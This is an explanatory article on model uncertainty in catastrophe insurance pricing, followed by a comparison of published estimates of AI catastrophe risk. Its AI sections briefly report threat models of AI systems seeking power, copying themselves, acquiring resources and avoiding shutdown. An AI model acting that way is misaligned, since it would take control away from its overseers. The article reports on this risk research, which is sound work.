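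The rules are much stricter about simulation error than about model uncertainty. At county level, the standard error from sampling must be less than 2.5% of the estimated average loss. The form for PMLs doesn't set a method for calculating the 10% and 90% levels. The modeller must list its assumptions and explain how uncertainty in the vulnerability functions affects the range, but the instructions don't mention event rates. Two modellers could therefore fill in the same columns with ranges that cover different sources of uncertainty, as AIR and EQECAT probably did in the older figures.

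### Weights, false precision and missing models

The calculations behind a band can make its edges look more exact than they are. Field and colleagues' mean is $3.94 billion, but it has a 78% chance of being off by more than 10%, so "about $4 billion" would be nearly as useful to an insurer. The edges of a band depend even more on judgement than its centre does, because they rest on options to which experts gave small, round weights. Nobody has evidence that could distinguish a 10% weight for a low earthquake rate from a 15% weight. An analyst can recalculate the band with different weights to show how far the edges move.

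A band also covers only the alternatives that the modelers included. Porter and colleagues used a single set of vulnerability functions, did not vary the building types or replacement costs, and left out clusters of earthquakes, such as damaging aftershocks. Field and colleagues say that clustering can affect the AAL much more than all the uncertainties in their tree. The factor of three either way therefore covers only part of the uncertainty, and the full range is probably wider.

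Such omissions can matter most in the tail. *Climate-Conditioned Cascade Modeling for Multi-Peril Reinsurance* (Karimi, Salavati and Shokrollahi, 2026) simulated linked disasters, such as a wildfire that strips a slope and makes a later debris flow more likely, and compared several ways of modelling the links. The choice of method barely changed prices for the central layers of reinsurance, but it materially changed the results in the far tail. The study used synthetic data, so the size of the effect may not carry over to real portfolios. Still, a band that varied every parameter but kept one assumption about the links could look adequate at 1-in-20 and be far too narrow at 1-in-500.

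In the worst case, the band leaves out a possible event. If a logic tree built before 2011 for the Japan Trench had used only the official maximum magnitudes, even its 95th percentile curve would have left out a magnitude 9 earthquake.

Adding a branch can make a forecast look less certain even though it is more complete. *Trimming the UCERF2 Hazard Logic Tree*, by Porter, Field and Milner, gives 480 branches for California's previous forecast. The time-dependent UCERF3 has 5,760. The increase doesn't mean that scientists knew less about the faults. But a vendor that adds a source of uncertainty will often publish a wider band than a competitor that ignores it, and customers may prefer the competitor. Guy Carpenter asks modelling firms to lead the discussion of uncertainty "despite the apparent competitive disadvantage of transparency".

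## Setting premiums and capital when models disagree

A band shows how far the models disagree, but the insurer still has to choose one premium and one amount of capital. A blended curve gives a single probability for each loss, and the insurer has to decide separately how cautious to be about the disagreement behind it.

Suppose a broker offers an insurer a wind contract and a flood contract, each with a blended 1% yearly chance of a $500m loss. The insurer's two models agree about wind but differ widely about flood. The insurer might want a higher premium for flood, but it can't derive one from the model weights, because they are the same for both contracts. The weights represent beliefs about how likely each model is to be right, whereas wanting to charge more when models disagree is a preference, which economists call ambiguity aversion. An ambiguity-neutral insurer would charge the same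 for both contracts, and an ambiguity-seeking one would charge less for flood.

The usual illustration is a thought experiment that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 balls in an unknown mix. Many people prefer to bet on the known urn whichever colour wins. A belief that the unknown urn has fewer than 50 red balls can't explain this, because people who held it would choose that urn when black wins.

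### How capital enters the premium

Dietz and Niehörster assume that an insurer maximises its expected profit but must keep its chance of ruin below a set level, such as 0.5% a year. The premium for a new contract is then:

Premium = expected loss + cost of capital × (capital needed with the contract − capital needed without it)

Suppose an insurer needs $400m of capital for its existing portfolio and $460m if it adds a contract with an expected loss of $3m a year. If investors want a 10% return, the extra $60m costs $6m a year and the premium is $9m, before administrative costs.

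With one loss curve, the capital is simply the 1-in-200 loss. With several, the insurer could blend them first. Dietz and Walker (2016), in *Ambiguity and insurance*, propose the alpha-maxmin rule instead, which uses only the highest and lowest models:

Capital = α × (highest model's loss) + (1 − α) × (lowest model's loss)

Both losses are at the chosen probability, and α, between zero and one, measures the insurer's caution. If three models put the 1-in-200 loss at $300m, $350m and $500m, the capital is $400m with α = 0.5 and $500m with α = 1. The middle model doesn't affect the capital, but it does affect the expected loss, which is still a weighted average over all the models.

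The published formula differs slightly from this description. It averages the highest and lowest probabilities of exceeding a loss, then finds the loss at which that average meets the target. With two models and α = 0.5, the published formula is a frequency blend and the description above is a severity blend. In Mao's example, these gave 1-in-100 losses of 4,400 and 3,905 respectively. Dietz and Walker average the losses when they derive prices, so the calculations below do the same.

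### The price of ambiguity

Dietz and Walker work out the extra premium for several simple cases. In one of them, the models agree on the spread of losses but not on the mean, and the insurer thinks the true mean is equally likely to be anywhere in a range. Their formula simplifies to:

Ambiguity load = (2α − 1) × half the width of the range × y/(1 + y)

Here y is the cost of capital. The last factor is a little below y because the premium itself helps pay for losses. If the mean loss is between $20m and $60m and y is 10%, the load is zero when α = 0.5, $0.9m when α = 0.75 and $1.8m when α = 1.

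Dietz and Walker describe this load as rising with the ambiguity of the insurer's existing portfolio. But they also assume that the same models give the more pessimistic loss estimates for every contract, which makes the terms for the existing portfolio cancel out. The new contract then adds its full range of doubt however much the insurer already covers, so doubt about a shared model doesn't diversify here either.

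The result changes if the models disagree about where disasters will strike. Suppose an insurer's Florida portfolio has a 1-in-200 loss of $500m in Model A and $300m in Model B. Model B estimates higher Texas losses than Model A, and adding a Texas contract raises the two figures to $520m and $420m. With α = 1, the insurer needs $20m more capital. With α = 0.5, it needs $70m more, because the average rises from $400m to $470m. The more cautious insurer (α = 1) therefore charges less for the contract, because it partly hedges the insurer's uncertainty about Florida.

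### Fifteen models of Florida hurricanes

Dietz and Niehörster applied the rule to about five million homes in Florida. They had 15 estimates of hurricane activity, made by translating global climate model results into Atlantic storm rates in different ways. They ran each set of rates through the same simplified RMS loss model to get 15 loss curves. The insurer had no other business, gave every model equal weight, held capital for a 1-in-200 loss and paid 10% for it.

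The premium ranged from $8.8 billion to $16.3 billion depending on which model the insurer used. The table compares ways of using all 15 models. Dietz and Niehörster give the multiplier that would raise each blend's premium to the α = 0.5 level, so each blended premium here is the α = 0.5 premium divided by that multiplier.

| Method | Expected loss ($bn) | Capital ($bn) | Premium ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
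| Frequency blend | 3.8 | about 60 | about 9.8 |
| Severity blend | 3.8 | about 67 | about 10.5 |
| α = 0.5 | 3.8 | 75 | 11.3 |
| α = 1 | 3.8 | 98 | 13.6 |
| Most pessimistic model alone | 6.5 | 98 | 16.3 |

Most of the premium pays for capital, so the choice of method has a large effect on the premium even though it leaves the expected loss unchanged. The frequency blend gave a lower premium than 12 of the 15 models on their own. Based on the figures above, the frequency blend corresponds to an α of about 0.2 and the severity blend to about 0.3.

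Dietz and Niehörster conclude that blending can imply low aversion to ambiguity, or even a taste for it. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because an α of 0.5 is neutral only if the models are spread symmetrically around a centre, as both papers acknowledge, and these 15 models included a pessimistic outlier. In the earlier example with 14 models at $100m and an outlier at $250m, the severity blend of $110m corresponds to an α of 0.07, while the supposedly neutral α of 0.5 corresponds to $175m. An insurer that holds $110m has not shown a taste for ambiguity.

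Removing the Florida outlier supports this reading. The premium for α = 0.5 drops to $10.07 billion, almost the same as the severity blend's $10.11 billion. The frequency blend's premium is still about 8% lower, at $9.3 billion.

When the insurer had to hold capital for a 1-in-500 loss instead, raising α from 0.5 to 1 increased the premium by 16%, compared with 20% before. The models' loss estimates were a little closer together at that return period. Vendors' full models may give different results, because these 15 differed only in their hurricane rates.

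### Six damage functions for Dominica

The other study covers 3,000 low-income homes on the Caribbean island of Dominica. It uses one hurricane model, and the disagreement comes from six damage functions for different standards of construction, from no storm protection to a full retrofit. Single-model premiums ranged from $469,580 to about $1.4m.

With α = 0.5, the premium was $934,322, which was five times the expected loss and higher than the premiums from five of the six individual models. With α = 1, the premium was 43% higher than with α = 0.5. Both blends again gave lower premiums than α = 0.5, by about 8% for severity blending and 23% for frequency blending.

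This result depends on the model weights. Dietz and Niehörster raised the no-protection model's weight from 17%, its share when all six models are weighted equally, and kept the other five weights equal to one another. The severity blend's premium exceeded the premium for α = 0.5 once that weight passed 28%, but the frequency blend's premium exceeded it only above 69%. An insurer that believed most of the houses had no protection would give that model well over 28%, but might not give it 69%. It could also inspect a sample of the houses, which would reduce this kind of disagreement much faster than waiting for hurricanes.

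### Objections to the alpha-maxmin rule

Nobody knows what α should be. Dietz and Niehörster suggest that an insurer calculate the premiums for several values of α and decide which value it finds reasonable, probably between 0.5 and 1. This allows the same abuse as choosing model weights after seeing the probable maximum loss, since an insurer that wants to win a contract can pick whichever α gives a competitive price.

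A more serious problem is that the capital doesn't depend on how credible each model is. The insurer holds the same amount whether it gives the model with the highest loss a 1% or a 50% chance of being right. The rule also isn't reliably cautious. If the models' 1-in-200 losses run from $300m to $500m, an insurer with α = 0.5 holds $400m. Adding a poor model with a loss of $100m reduces its capital to $300m, even if it gives that model little chance of being right.

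Outliers therefore have a lot of influence on the premium. Removing the pessimistic Florida model cut the premium for α = 0.5 by 11%, but cut the severity blend's premium by only about 3%. When Dietz and Niehörster left out each model in turn, the premium barely changed unless they removed one of the two extremes. They infer that insurers should acquire the most and least pessimistic models. But an insurer usually has to run a model on its own portfolio to find out whether it is extreme. Using only the two extremes also overstated the expected loss in Florida, because the model with the lowest 1-in-200 loss had a fairly high average loss.

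Dietz and Walker note that the theory behind such a rule concerns individuals and social planners, and they leave open whether it is rational for a company to follow it. The rule also does not account for losses worse than those in the most pessimistic model considered. For these, Dietz and Niehörster accept that a rough multiplier on the premium may be justified.

### Combining weights with caution

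The smooth ambiguity model of Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, keeps the model weights and adds a separate measure of caution. The decision-maker works out the expected utility of a choice under each model, applies a function φ to each result, and averages with the weights:

Value = w₁φ(U₁) + w₂φ(U₂) + …

Here Uᵢ is the expected utility if model i is right. If φ is a straight line, this ranks choices as an ordinary weighted average would. If φ curves downwards, a drop in expected utility under one model counts for more than an equal rise under another, so the decision-maker prefers choices whose value depends less on which model is right.

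Take a contract with an expected loss of $1m in one model and $3m in the other, and an insurer that cares only about expected profit within each model. With φ(U) = −exp(−aU), where a measures aversion to ambiguity and money is in millions, the lowest premium it would accept is:

| Weight on the higher model | No aversion | a = 0.5 | a = 2 | Worst case only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $2.00m | $2.24m | $2.66m | $3.00m |
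| 10% | $1.20m | $1.32m | $1.92m | $3.00m |

The premium falls when the pessimistic model loses credibility, except in the last column. Klibanoff and colleagues show that their model approaches relying entirely on the worst case as ambiguity aversion goes to infinity.

This seems a better description of what a careful insurer would want, but it requires more inputs. The insurer needs model weights, which it can rarely support with evidence about the tail, and a value for a, which is no more settled than the value of α. *Model and Predictive Uncertainty* (Denti and Pomatto, 2022) gives the approach a firmer basis in axioms about choice. It pays special attention to the case in which the decision-maker believes that data could eventually identify the true model, though for a 1-in-200 loss that may take centuries.

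Larry Epstein objected to the smooth ambiguity model in 2010 with thought experiments similar to Ellsberg's, and *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model* replies that these experiments pose no paradox for the model.

### The case for using the blend alone

A Bayesian would object to any extra load for model disagreement. If the weights match the insurer's beliefs, the probability of ruin from the frequency blend already includes its doubt about the models. An insurer that adds more capital because the models disagree is acting as if the pessimistic model were more likely than it believes. It will also lose business to competitors that hold the same beliefs but don't charge the load.

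This approach can still require a lot of capital if the insurer blends the curves for whole portfolios. In the earlier example of 10,000 unconnected contracts, each with a 1% or 3% chance of a loss, an insurer that used the 2% average and treated the contracts as independent would prepare for about 236 losses at the 1-in-200 level. Blending the two portfolio curves raises that figure by 44%, to about 340, even if the insurer has no aversion to ambiguity. Some of what looks like a premium for ambiguity may be a correct allowance for errors that affect every contract at once.

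The weak point is the condition "if the weights are honest". Insurers often use equal weights because they have no idea which model is better, and a 0.5% chance of ruin calculated from such weights is less trustworthy than one based on a long record. An ambiguity load raises the price only of contracts on which the models disagree. A Bayesian could instead have a worried insurer aim for a lower chance of ruin, but that would raise the price of every contract, including those on which the models agree.

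The frequency blend still seems the better starting point for a one-year capital decision, because its assumptions are visible in the weights. An insurer that wants extra protection can add it as a separate amount and state the reason. If it adjusts the weights to be cautious instead, nobody can later separate that caution from its actual view of the models.

### How insurers price disagreement

Surveys show that insurance professionals do charge more when probabilities are uncertain. Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011), in *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?*, asked 80 people at US insurers, mostly actuaries, to price cover for a house that would produce a $100,000 claim if disaster struck. Two modelling firms supplied the probability. In one version, both firms said 1% a year. In another, they agreed only that it lay between 0.5% and 2%. In the third, one firm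 confidently said 0.5% and the other 2%. The premiums left out administrative costs and the cost of capital. These are the averages (geometric means) for one-year contracts:

| Hazard | Both firms say 1% | Agreed range | Conflicting estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | $1,137 | $1,614 | $1,479 |
| Flood | $1,342 | $1,620 | $1,758 |
| Hurricane | $1,369 | $1,549 | $1,765 |
| All | $1,281 | $1,596 | $1,668 |

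On average, the premium was 25% higher for an agreed range than for an agreed 1%, and 30% higher for conflicting estimates. Plain averaging could explain much of this apparent ambiguity aversion. The midpoint of 0.5% and 2% is 1.25%, so an ambiguity-neutral insurer that used the midpoint would also charge 25% more.

Cabantous and colleagues tried to check for this by subtracting the average expected loss from each premium, but they used $1,125 instead of $1,250. With the right figure, the average margin above the expected loss is $857 for a range and $823 for a conflict, compared with $632 when the firms agreed on 1%. Some aversion probably remains, though the gap is smaller than the paper reports.

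The evidence that insurers dislike conflicting estimates more than imprecise ones is mixed. *Ambiguity Aversion in the Field of Insurance* (Cabantous, 2007), an earlier survey of 78 French actuaries, found higher premiums for conflicting estimates than for an imprecise one. In the US survey, the differences overall and for flood and hurricane were too small to distinguish from chance. For fire, insurers charged significantly less when the firms' estimates conflicted.

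The insurers' opinions of the modelling firms also depended on the hazard. For fire, all the insurers rated the firms competent when both estimated a 1% probability, but only 60% did when the firms disagreed. For hurricanes, 66% rated them competent when they agreed and 69% when they disagreed, so disagreement did not lower the firms' ratings. About half the insurers (52%) found it unusual for two firms to agree on a precise hurricane probability, which was sensible because real hurricane models diverge widely.

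The insurers also priced a 20-year contract with a fixed annual premium. When estimates conflicted, their average premium was $1,624 a year, slightly less than for a one-year contract, even though a wrong probability matters more over 20 years because the error repeats every year.

These surveys can't be used to set α, because the alpha-maxmin rule applies all the caution to capital, whereas the respondents raised a premium that was meant to exclude the cost of capital. Their behaviour looks more like the rule of thumb that Dietz and Niehörster cite from a 1992 survey, in which many actuaries added a rough percentage, such as 25%, to the expected loss if the probability was uncertain.

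Belief and preference are also harder to separate in people than in formulas. Baillon, Cabantous and Wakker (2012), in *Aggregating imprecise or conflicting beliefs*, found in two experiments that attitudes to ambiguity affect how people combine conflicting estimates. An expert who dislikes ambiguity may therefore give the pessimistic model more weight than the evidence supports. If the insurer then adds an ambiguity load to a premium based on those weights, it charges for the same caution twice.

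## How far estimates of AI catastrophe disagree

Estimates of the risk from advanced AI often concern different harms over different periods, so part of the gap between them isn't disagreement. Two hurricane models run on the same buildings, by contrast, estimate the same loss. Most AI risk estimates come from surveys of AI researchers, forecasting panels and tournaments, arguments that multiply the probabilities of several steps, or quantitative models of one kind of harm.

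### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts ran the best-known survey of AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its methods guide, *FAQ*. Researchers answered the latest survey in December 2024, but the results came out only in September 2026. In the main risk question, respondents estimate the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The question sets no deadline. The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%, according to the Hungarian press report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026).

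*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that in 2023 the same question had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, from 1,321 answers. The median then doubled to 10%, while the mean rose by only two points. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when the share answering at least 10% rises from just under half to just over half.

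Answers within the survey vary widely. Across the three versions of the question, 51% of the 1,489 respondents in 2024 gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, gives the 25th percentile as 1%, so the middle half of the answers spans a factor of 25. But 72% of respondents wanted more research on AI safety, so Hanania goes too far in concluding that the field can't agree on anything.

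Estimates also depend on how the question is worded. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, in which different people answered different versions of the risk question. One version asked only about extinction or disempowerment caused by humans' inability to control advanced AI. Since AI could also cause these outcomes in other ways, the probability should be no higher than for the general question, but the median answer was 10%, twice the general question's median. In the journal version, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

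Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects that asking about extinction in this way skews the answers. A separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers gives this objection some support. Only 3% named existential risk when asked an open question about their main concern. However, someone can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about something else, so the two results don't contradict each other.

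The choice of respondents may matter even more. The 2024 survey invited 19,874 people who had published in six leading AI venues in 2023, and about 10% replied. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less there. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may also attract people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. Before a Harvard event on AI risk, the organisers asked the audience an adapted version of the question, and the mean answer was 50.5%. The audience had chosen to attend, and the adapted question also asked about "unimpeded" AI progress.

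Smaller surveys show a similar spread. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports on 50 Nordic researchers and experts, who considered extinction or a comparable permanent loss of control before 2050. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers in Gothenburg put it at 60% to 80%, others called it low, and a third group said nobody knows enough to estimate it. In a Cybernews survey of 103 AI researchers, more than four in ten gave at least 10% to an AI-caused catastrophe this century, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*

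### Forecasting panels and tournaments

Forecasting panels define the harm more tightly, so that someone could later check whether it happened. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly questions AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record in forecasting tournaments. Its survey of May and June 2026 asked about a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers:

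| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The institute says rapid progress raises the risk roughly fivefold, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the increase for 2030 is more than twelvefold. The rapid-progress figures are equivalent to a yearly chance of about 0.2% until 2050 and 0.1% after that.

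An overall figure requires a probability for each scenario. In *Introducing LEAP*, the average expert gave 23% to rapid progress and 28% to slow progress, which leaves 49% for something in between. If the risk by 2100 in that middle case is between 2% and 10%, the overall risk is about 4% to 8%. This range is only a rough guide, because the panel estimated what share of its members would later say that each scenario best matched reality, not how likely each scenario was. The institute corrected its wording after a reader pointed this out.

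LEAP also asked about a much smaller harm, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62% for experts, 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the public.

The superforecasters' answer is interesting because they were far less worried than experts about extreme harm in the institute's earlier Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. That tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. They made forecasts alone, then in teams, and won rewards for persuading others as well as for forecasting. These were the median estimates for AI-caused harm by 2100:

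| Harm | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of people die within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction, or fewer than 5,000 survivors | 0.38% | 3% |

The experts' figure is nearly six times as high for the first harm and eight times as high for the second. The disagreement was therefore mostly about whether AI would kill hundreds of millions of people, and less about whether such a disaster would then kill everyone. Months of argument did little to narrow the gap. Individual estimates for extinction varied far more, from below one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37% at the 95th.

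A different panel gave much higher figures for harm in the next few years. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study, in which experts answer over several rounds and can revise their views after seeing the group's. Its 272 experts judged that, if developers and governments carry on as usual, 18 of the 24 AI risks they considered each had a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome in 2025–2030, for example over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

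If each of the 18 risks had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸) with independent risks and 10% if they all described the same disaster. The LEAP experts' answers imply about a 15% chance by 2031 of an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. That figure reflects their one-in-four estimate that such an event, if it happens by 2050, will happen by 2031. The definitions may explain some of the gap, since the Delphi list includes environmental harm and unemployment, which could cost $100 billion without any single event. Still, the Delphi experts seem to expect more harm soon than the LEAP experts do.

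### What sceptics and worried forecasters still disagreed about

The 2022 tournament left open whether the two sides would agree if they understood each other's reasons better. In 2023, the institute brought together 11 sceptics, mainly superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI, all specialists in AI or its risks. For eight weeks they read background material, debated, and answered questions about what would change their minds.

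The main question was how likely AI is to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The final medians still differed by a factor of more than 160.

Both groups thought very powerful AI was likely this century, and their forecasts for the next few years were often similar. They disagreed about what would happen later. The concerned participants thought AI systems could develop goals that conflict with human ones and that people might fail to correct this in time. The sceptics expected slower change and more effective human responses, and they wanted stronger evidence before assigning much probability to an unprecedented event.

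The participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be settled by 2030 and would shift their estimates the most. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would conclude that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers calculated that learning the answer would close, on average, only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap, so the two sides may still disagree widely in 2030.

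The two groups were much closer when asked about severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, which included extinction, large falls in population and very low well-being. The sceptics' median estimate was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon the harm could come and how extreme it could be. The study had only 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed, so the medians are weak evidence of how common either view is.

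### Arguments broken into steps

An analyst can also split the path to catastrophe into steps and estimate each one, given that the earlier ones have happened. In a 2021 report, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith did this for catastrophe by 2070 from AI systems that seek power in ways their designers didn't intend:

| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps |
|---|---|
| People can build AI that plans and understands the world well enough to seek power | 65% |
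| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems seek power in ways that do great damage | 65% |
| Humanity permanently loses control as a result | 40% |
| This loss of control is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is 5.1%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

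The advantage of this method is that a critic has to say which step is wrong. But moderate disagreements about each step multiply into a large difference in the result. Someone who halves every probability in the table gets 0.08%, while someone who puts every step at 90% gets 53%. A longer list of steps also tends to produce a smaller product, because people rarely give any step a probability of 99%. And the product covers only one route to catastrophe, so it leaves out others, such as deliberate misuse.

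### A model of AI-enabled cyber attacks

Models of a single kind of harm come closest to an insurer's catastrophe model. SaferAI, a French non-profit, published nine of them for AI-enabled cyber attacks in December 2025. Each covers one scenario, with a given type of attacker and target. It splits the attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, and estimates how AI would change the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the damage they do.

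Two benchmarks link the scenario to AI capability. Cybench consists of hacking competition tasks, and BountyBench tests whether AI can find, exploit and fix weaknesses in real software. Experts, some human and others simulated by language models, estimate how much an AI system with a given benchmark result would help an attacker with each part of the scenario.

Here is the calculation with invented figures for one type of extortion attack. Without AI, the four steps of an attack succeed 40%, 50%, 30% and 50% of the time, so an attempt succeeds 3% of the time. AI raises the first three to 50%, 60% and 35%, so an attempt succeeds 5.25% of the time.

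| Factor | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking groups | 20 | 30 |
| Attempts per group per year | 5 | 8 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 3% | 5.25% |
| Average loss per success | $2m | $2m |
| Expected yearly loss | $6m | $25.2m |

The loss is 4.2 times as high with AI. More attempts account for a factor of 2.4 and a higher success rate for a factor of 1.75, so a defender can see that the increase in attempts matters more.

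The experts give a range for each factor. A Monte Carlo simulation draws a value from each range and multiplies the values together, thousands of times. Suppose the experts are 90% sure that each of the four factors lies between half and double its central value. If their errors are independent and lognormally distributed, the 90% range for the yearly loss is about $6m to $101m. If one mistake, such as reading too much into a benchmark score, pushes all four factors the same way, the range is about $1.6m to $403m. Simulated experts based on the same language model could easily share such a mistake.

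This distribution shows uncertainty about the *expected* yearly loss. It isn't an EP curve, because it leaves out how much actual losses would vary from year to year even if every factor were known. In the invented example there would be about 13 successful attacks a year, so chance would move the total by roughly 28% either way. Chance would matter far more for a rare attack. An expected loss of $25m could also come from a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $25 billion, and an insurer would need to hold a very different amount of capital against that risk.

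SaferAI's approach makes its assumptions easy to challenge and update. Its least reliable step is probably the inference from benchmark results to real attacks, since a system that solves set problems may do worse against a defended network, and defenders can use AI too. The nine scenarios don't add up to total cyber risk, and they can't be used to estimate the probability of extinction.

### Which estimates can be compared

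Each row of this table gives estimates for a different question. Group figures are medians, except for the Nordic survey, where the table gives the range of answers.

| Harm caused by AI | Deadline and assumptions | Estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Event with 50 deaths or $100bn in damage | By 2050 | LEAP 2026: experts 62%, superforecasters 70%, public 35% |
| Over 10% of people die within five years | By 2100 | 2022 tournament: superforecasters 2.13%, experts 12% |
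| Over 10% of people die within five years | By 2100, given slow or rapid AI progress | LEAP 2026 experts: 2% if slow, 10% if rapid |
| Extinction | By 2100 | 2022 tournament: superforecasters 0.38%, experts 3% |
| Extinction or unrecoverable collapse | By 2100 | 2023 debate: sceptics 0.12%, concerned 20% |
| Extinction or severe, permanent disempowerment | No deadline | AI researchers: 5% in 2023, 10% in 2024 |
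| Extinction or permanent loss of control | Before 2050 | 50 Nordic researchers: from low to 60–80% |
| Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | By 2070 | Carlsmith, 2021: 5% |
| Extinction | Within ten years | Evan Hubinger, 2026: over 10% |
| Extinction | Within three years, without regulation or a slowdown | Marcus Williams, 2026: 70% |

The last two rows are personal estimates. Hubinger works on AI alignment at Anthropic, and the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports his figure. Williams works at OpenAI. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports his figure and an estimate of about 50%, with no deadline, from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. People who volunteer such figures aren't a random sample. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý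 výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Irving gave his in a series of interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research, which found participants through its own contacts and acknowledges that they aren't representative.

The 10% figure appears several times with different meanings. For the surveyed researchers, it covers disempowerment, which everyone might survive, and has no deadline. For the LEAP experts, it covers only deaths and is conditional on rapid progress. A person could consistently accept both estimates or only one.

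Some estimates still differ after allowing for definitions and deadlines. The LEAP figures imply that, if AI progresses rapidly, there is about a 2% chance that it kills more than a tenth of humanity in the next ten years. Hubinger puts the chance of extinction, a narrower harm, at more than 10% over the same period, without assuming rapid progress. This gap reflects a disagreement about AI or about how people will respond to it.

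Assumptions about policy are harder to separate because most questions don't specify them. In the Delphi study, experts gave 18 risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophe, but only five when they assumed practical mitigations. Some LEAP forecasters expected smaller disasters to trigger protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity, so their estimates already include a policy response.

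Suppose two forecasters both put the risk at 2% with strong regulation and 20% without it. The first thinks strong regulation has an 80% chance and reports an overall risk of 5.6%. The second gives it a 20% chance and reports 16.4%. They agree about the technology and differ only in what they expect governments to do. Researchers could detect this by asking forecasters for the probability of strong regulation and for the risk with and without it.

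## Applying the insurance methods to AI risk estimates

An insurer with several hurricane models runs them on the same buildings, gets a loss curve from each, blends the curves, shows the spread and decides how much capital to hold. Someone with several estimates of AI risk can try the same steps. The choice of averaging method matters much more for AI risk, because the estimates often differ by a factor of ten or a hundred.

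### Asking every source the same question

An insurer can rerun a hurricane model with a different deductible, but an analyst can't reliably convert a survey answer about extinction with no deadline into an estimate for a specific date. The only reliable way to get comparable estimates is to go back to the sources and ask them all about the same harm, date and policy assumptions.

Converting old answers with a formula is a poor substitute for asking experts directly. The LEAP experts gave a 10% chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress is rapid. Assuming a constant yearly risk, the chance by 2050 would be 3.4%, but the same experts said 5% when asked directly. Converting between harms is harder. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' median for extinction was 18% of their median for the deaths of a tenth of humanity. For the experts, the ratio was 25%,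 so no single conversion factor fits both groups. There seems to be no data for converting "disempowerment" into deaths.

### A curve instead of one number

The next step is to ask each source for the probability of harm above several levels of severity. These are invented answers from three invented sources, for harm caused by AI by 2050:

| Harm at least this bad | Source A | Source B | Source C | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
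|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 deaths | 10% | 40% | 60% | 37% | 32% |
| 1 million deaths | 2% | 8% | 40% | 17% | 9.6% |
| A tenth of humanity dies | 0.1% | 1% | 20% | 7.0% | 1.3% |
| Extinction | 0.01% | 0.2% | 10% | 3.4% | 0.28% |

A's and C's estimates differ by a factor of six for a disaster with 1,000 deaths and by a factor of 1,000 for extinction. Asking only about extinction would have hidden their closer agreement on the smaller disaster. The curve also shows when a source's answers are inconsistent because it gives a worse harm a higher probability than a milder one that includes it.

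The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament came fairly close to this, since its questions covered more than one severity. LEAP's question about an event with 50 deaths can't simply be used to extend those curves, because it went to different people four years later and had a different deadline.

### Three pooling rules

The third row of the table has estimates of 0.1%, 1% and 20%. Their arithmetic mean is 7.0% and their median is 1%. To get the geometric mean of odds, the analyst turns each probability into odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, which gives 1 to 999, 1 to 99 and 1 to 4. The cube root of their product is about 1 to 73, or a probability of 1.3%.

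The arithmetic mean is a frequency blend with equal weights. The geometric mean of odds is a geometric frequency blend corrected so that the probabilities add up to 100%. The uncorrected blend gives 1.26% for the catastrophe and 92.5% for no catastrophe, which add up to 94%. Dividing both by their sum gives 1.3% for the catastrophe.

Severity blending needs the whole curve and works badly here. At a probability of 10%, A's curve gives 1,000 deaths, B's gives somewhat under a million and C's gives extinction, or about 8 billion. The average is 2.7 billion deaths, which A and B have almost no influence on.

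The rules also respond to different changes:

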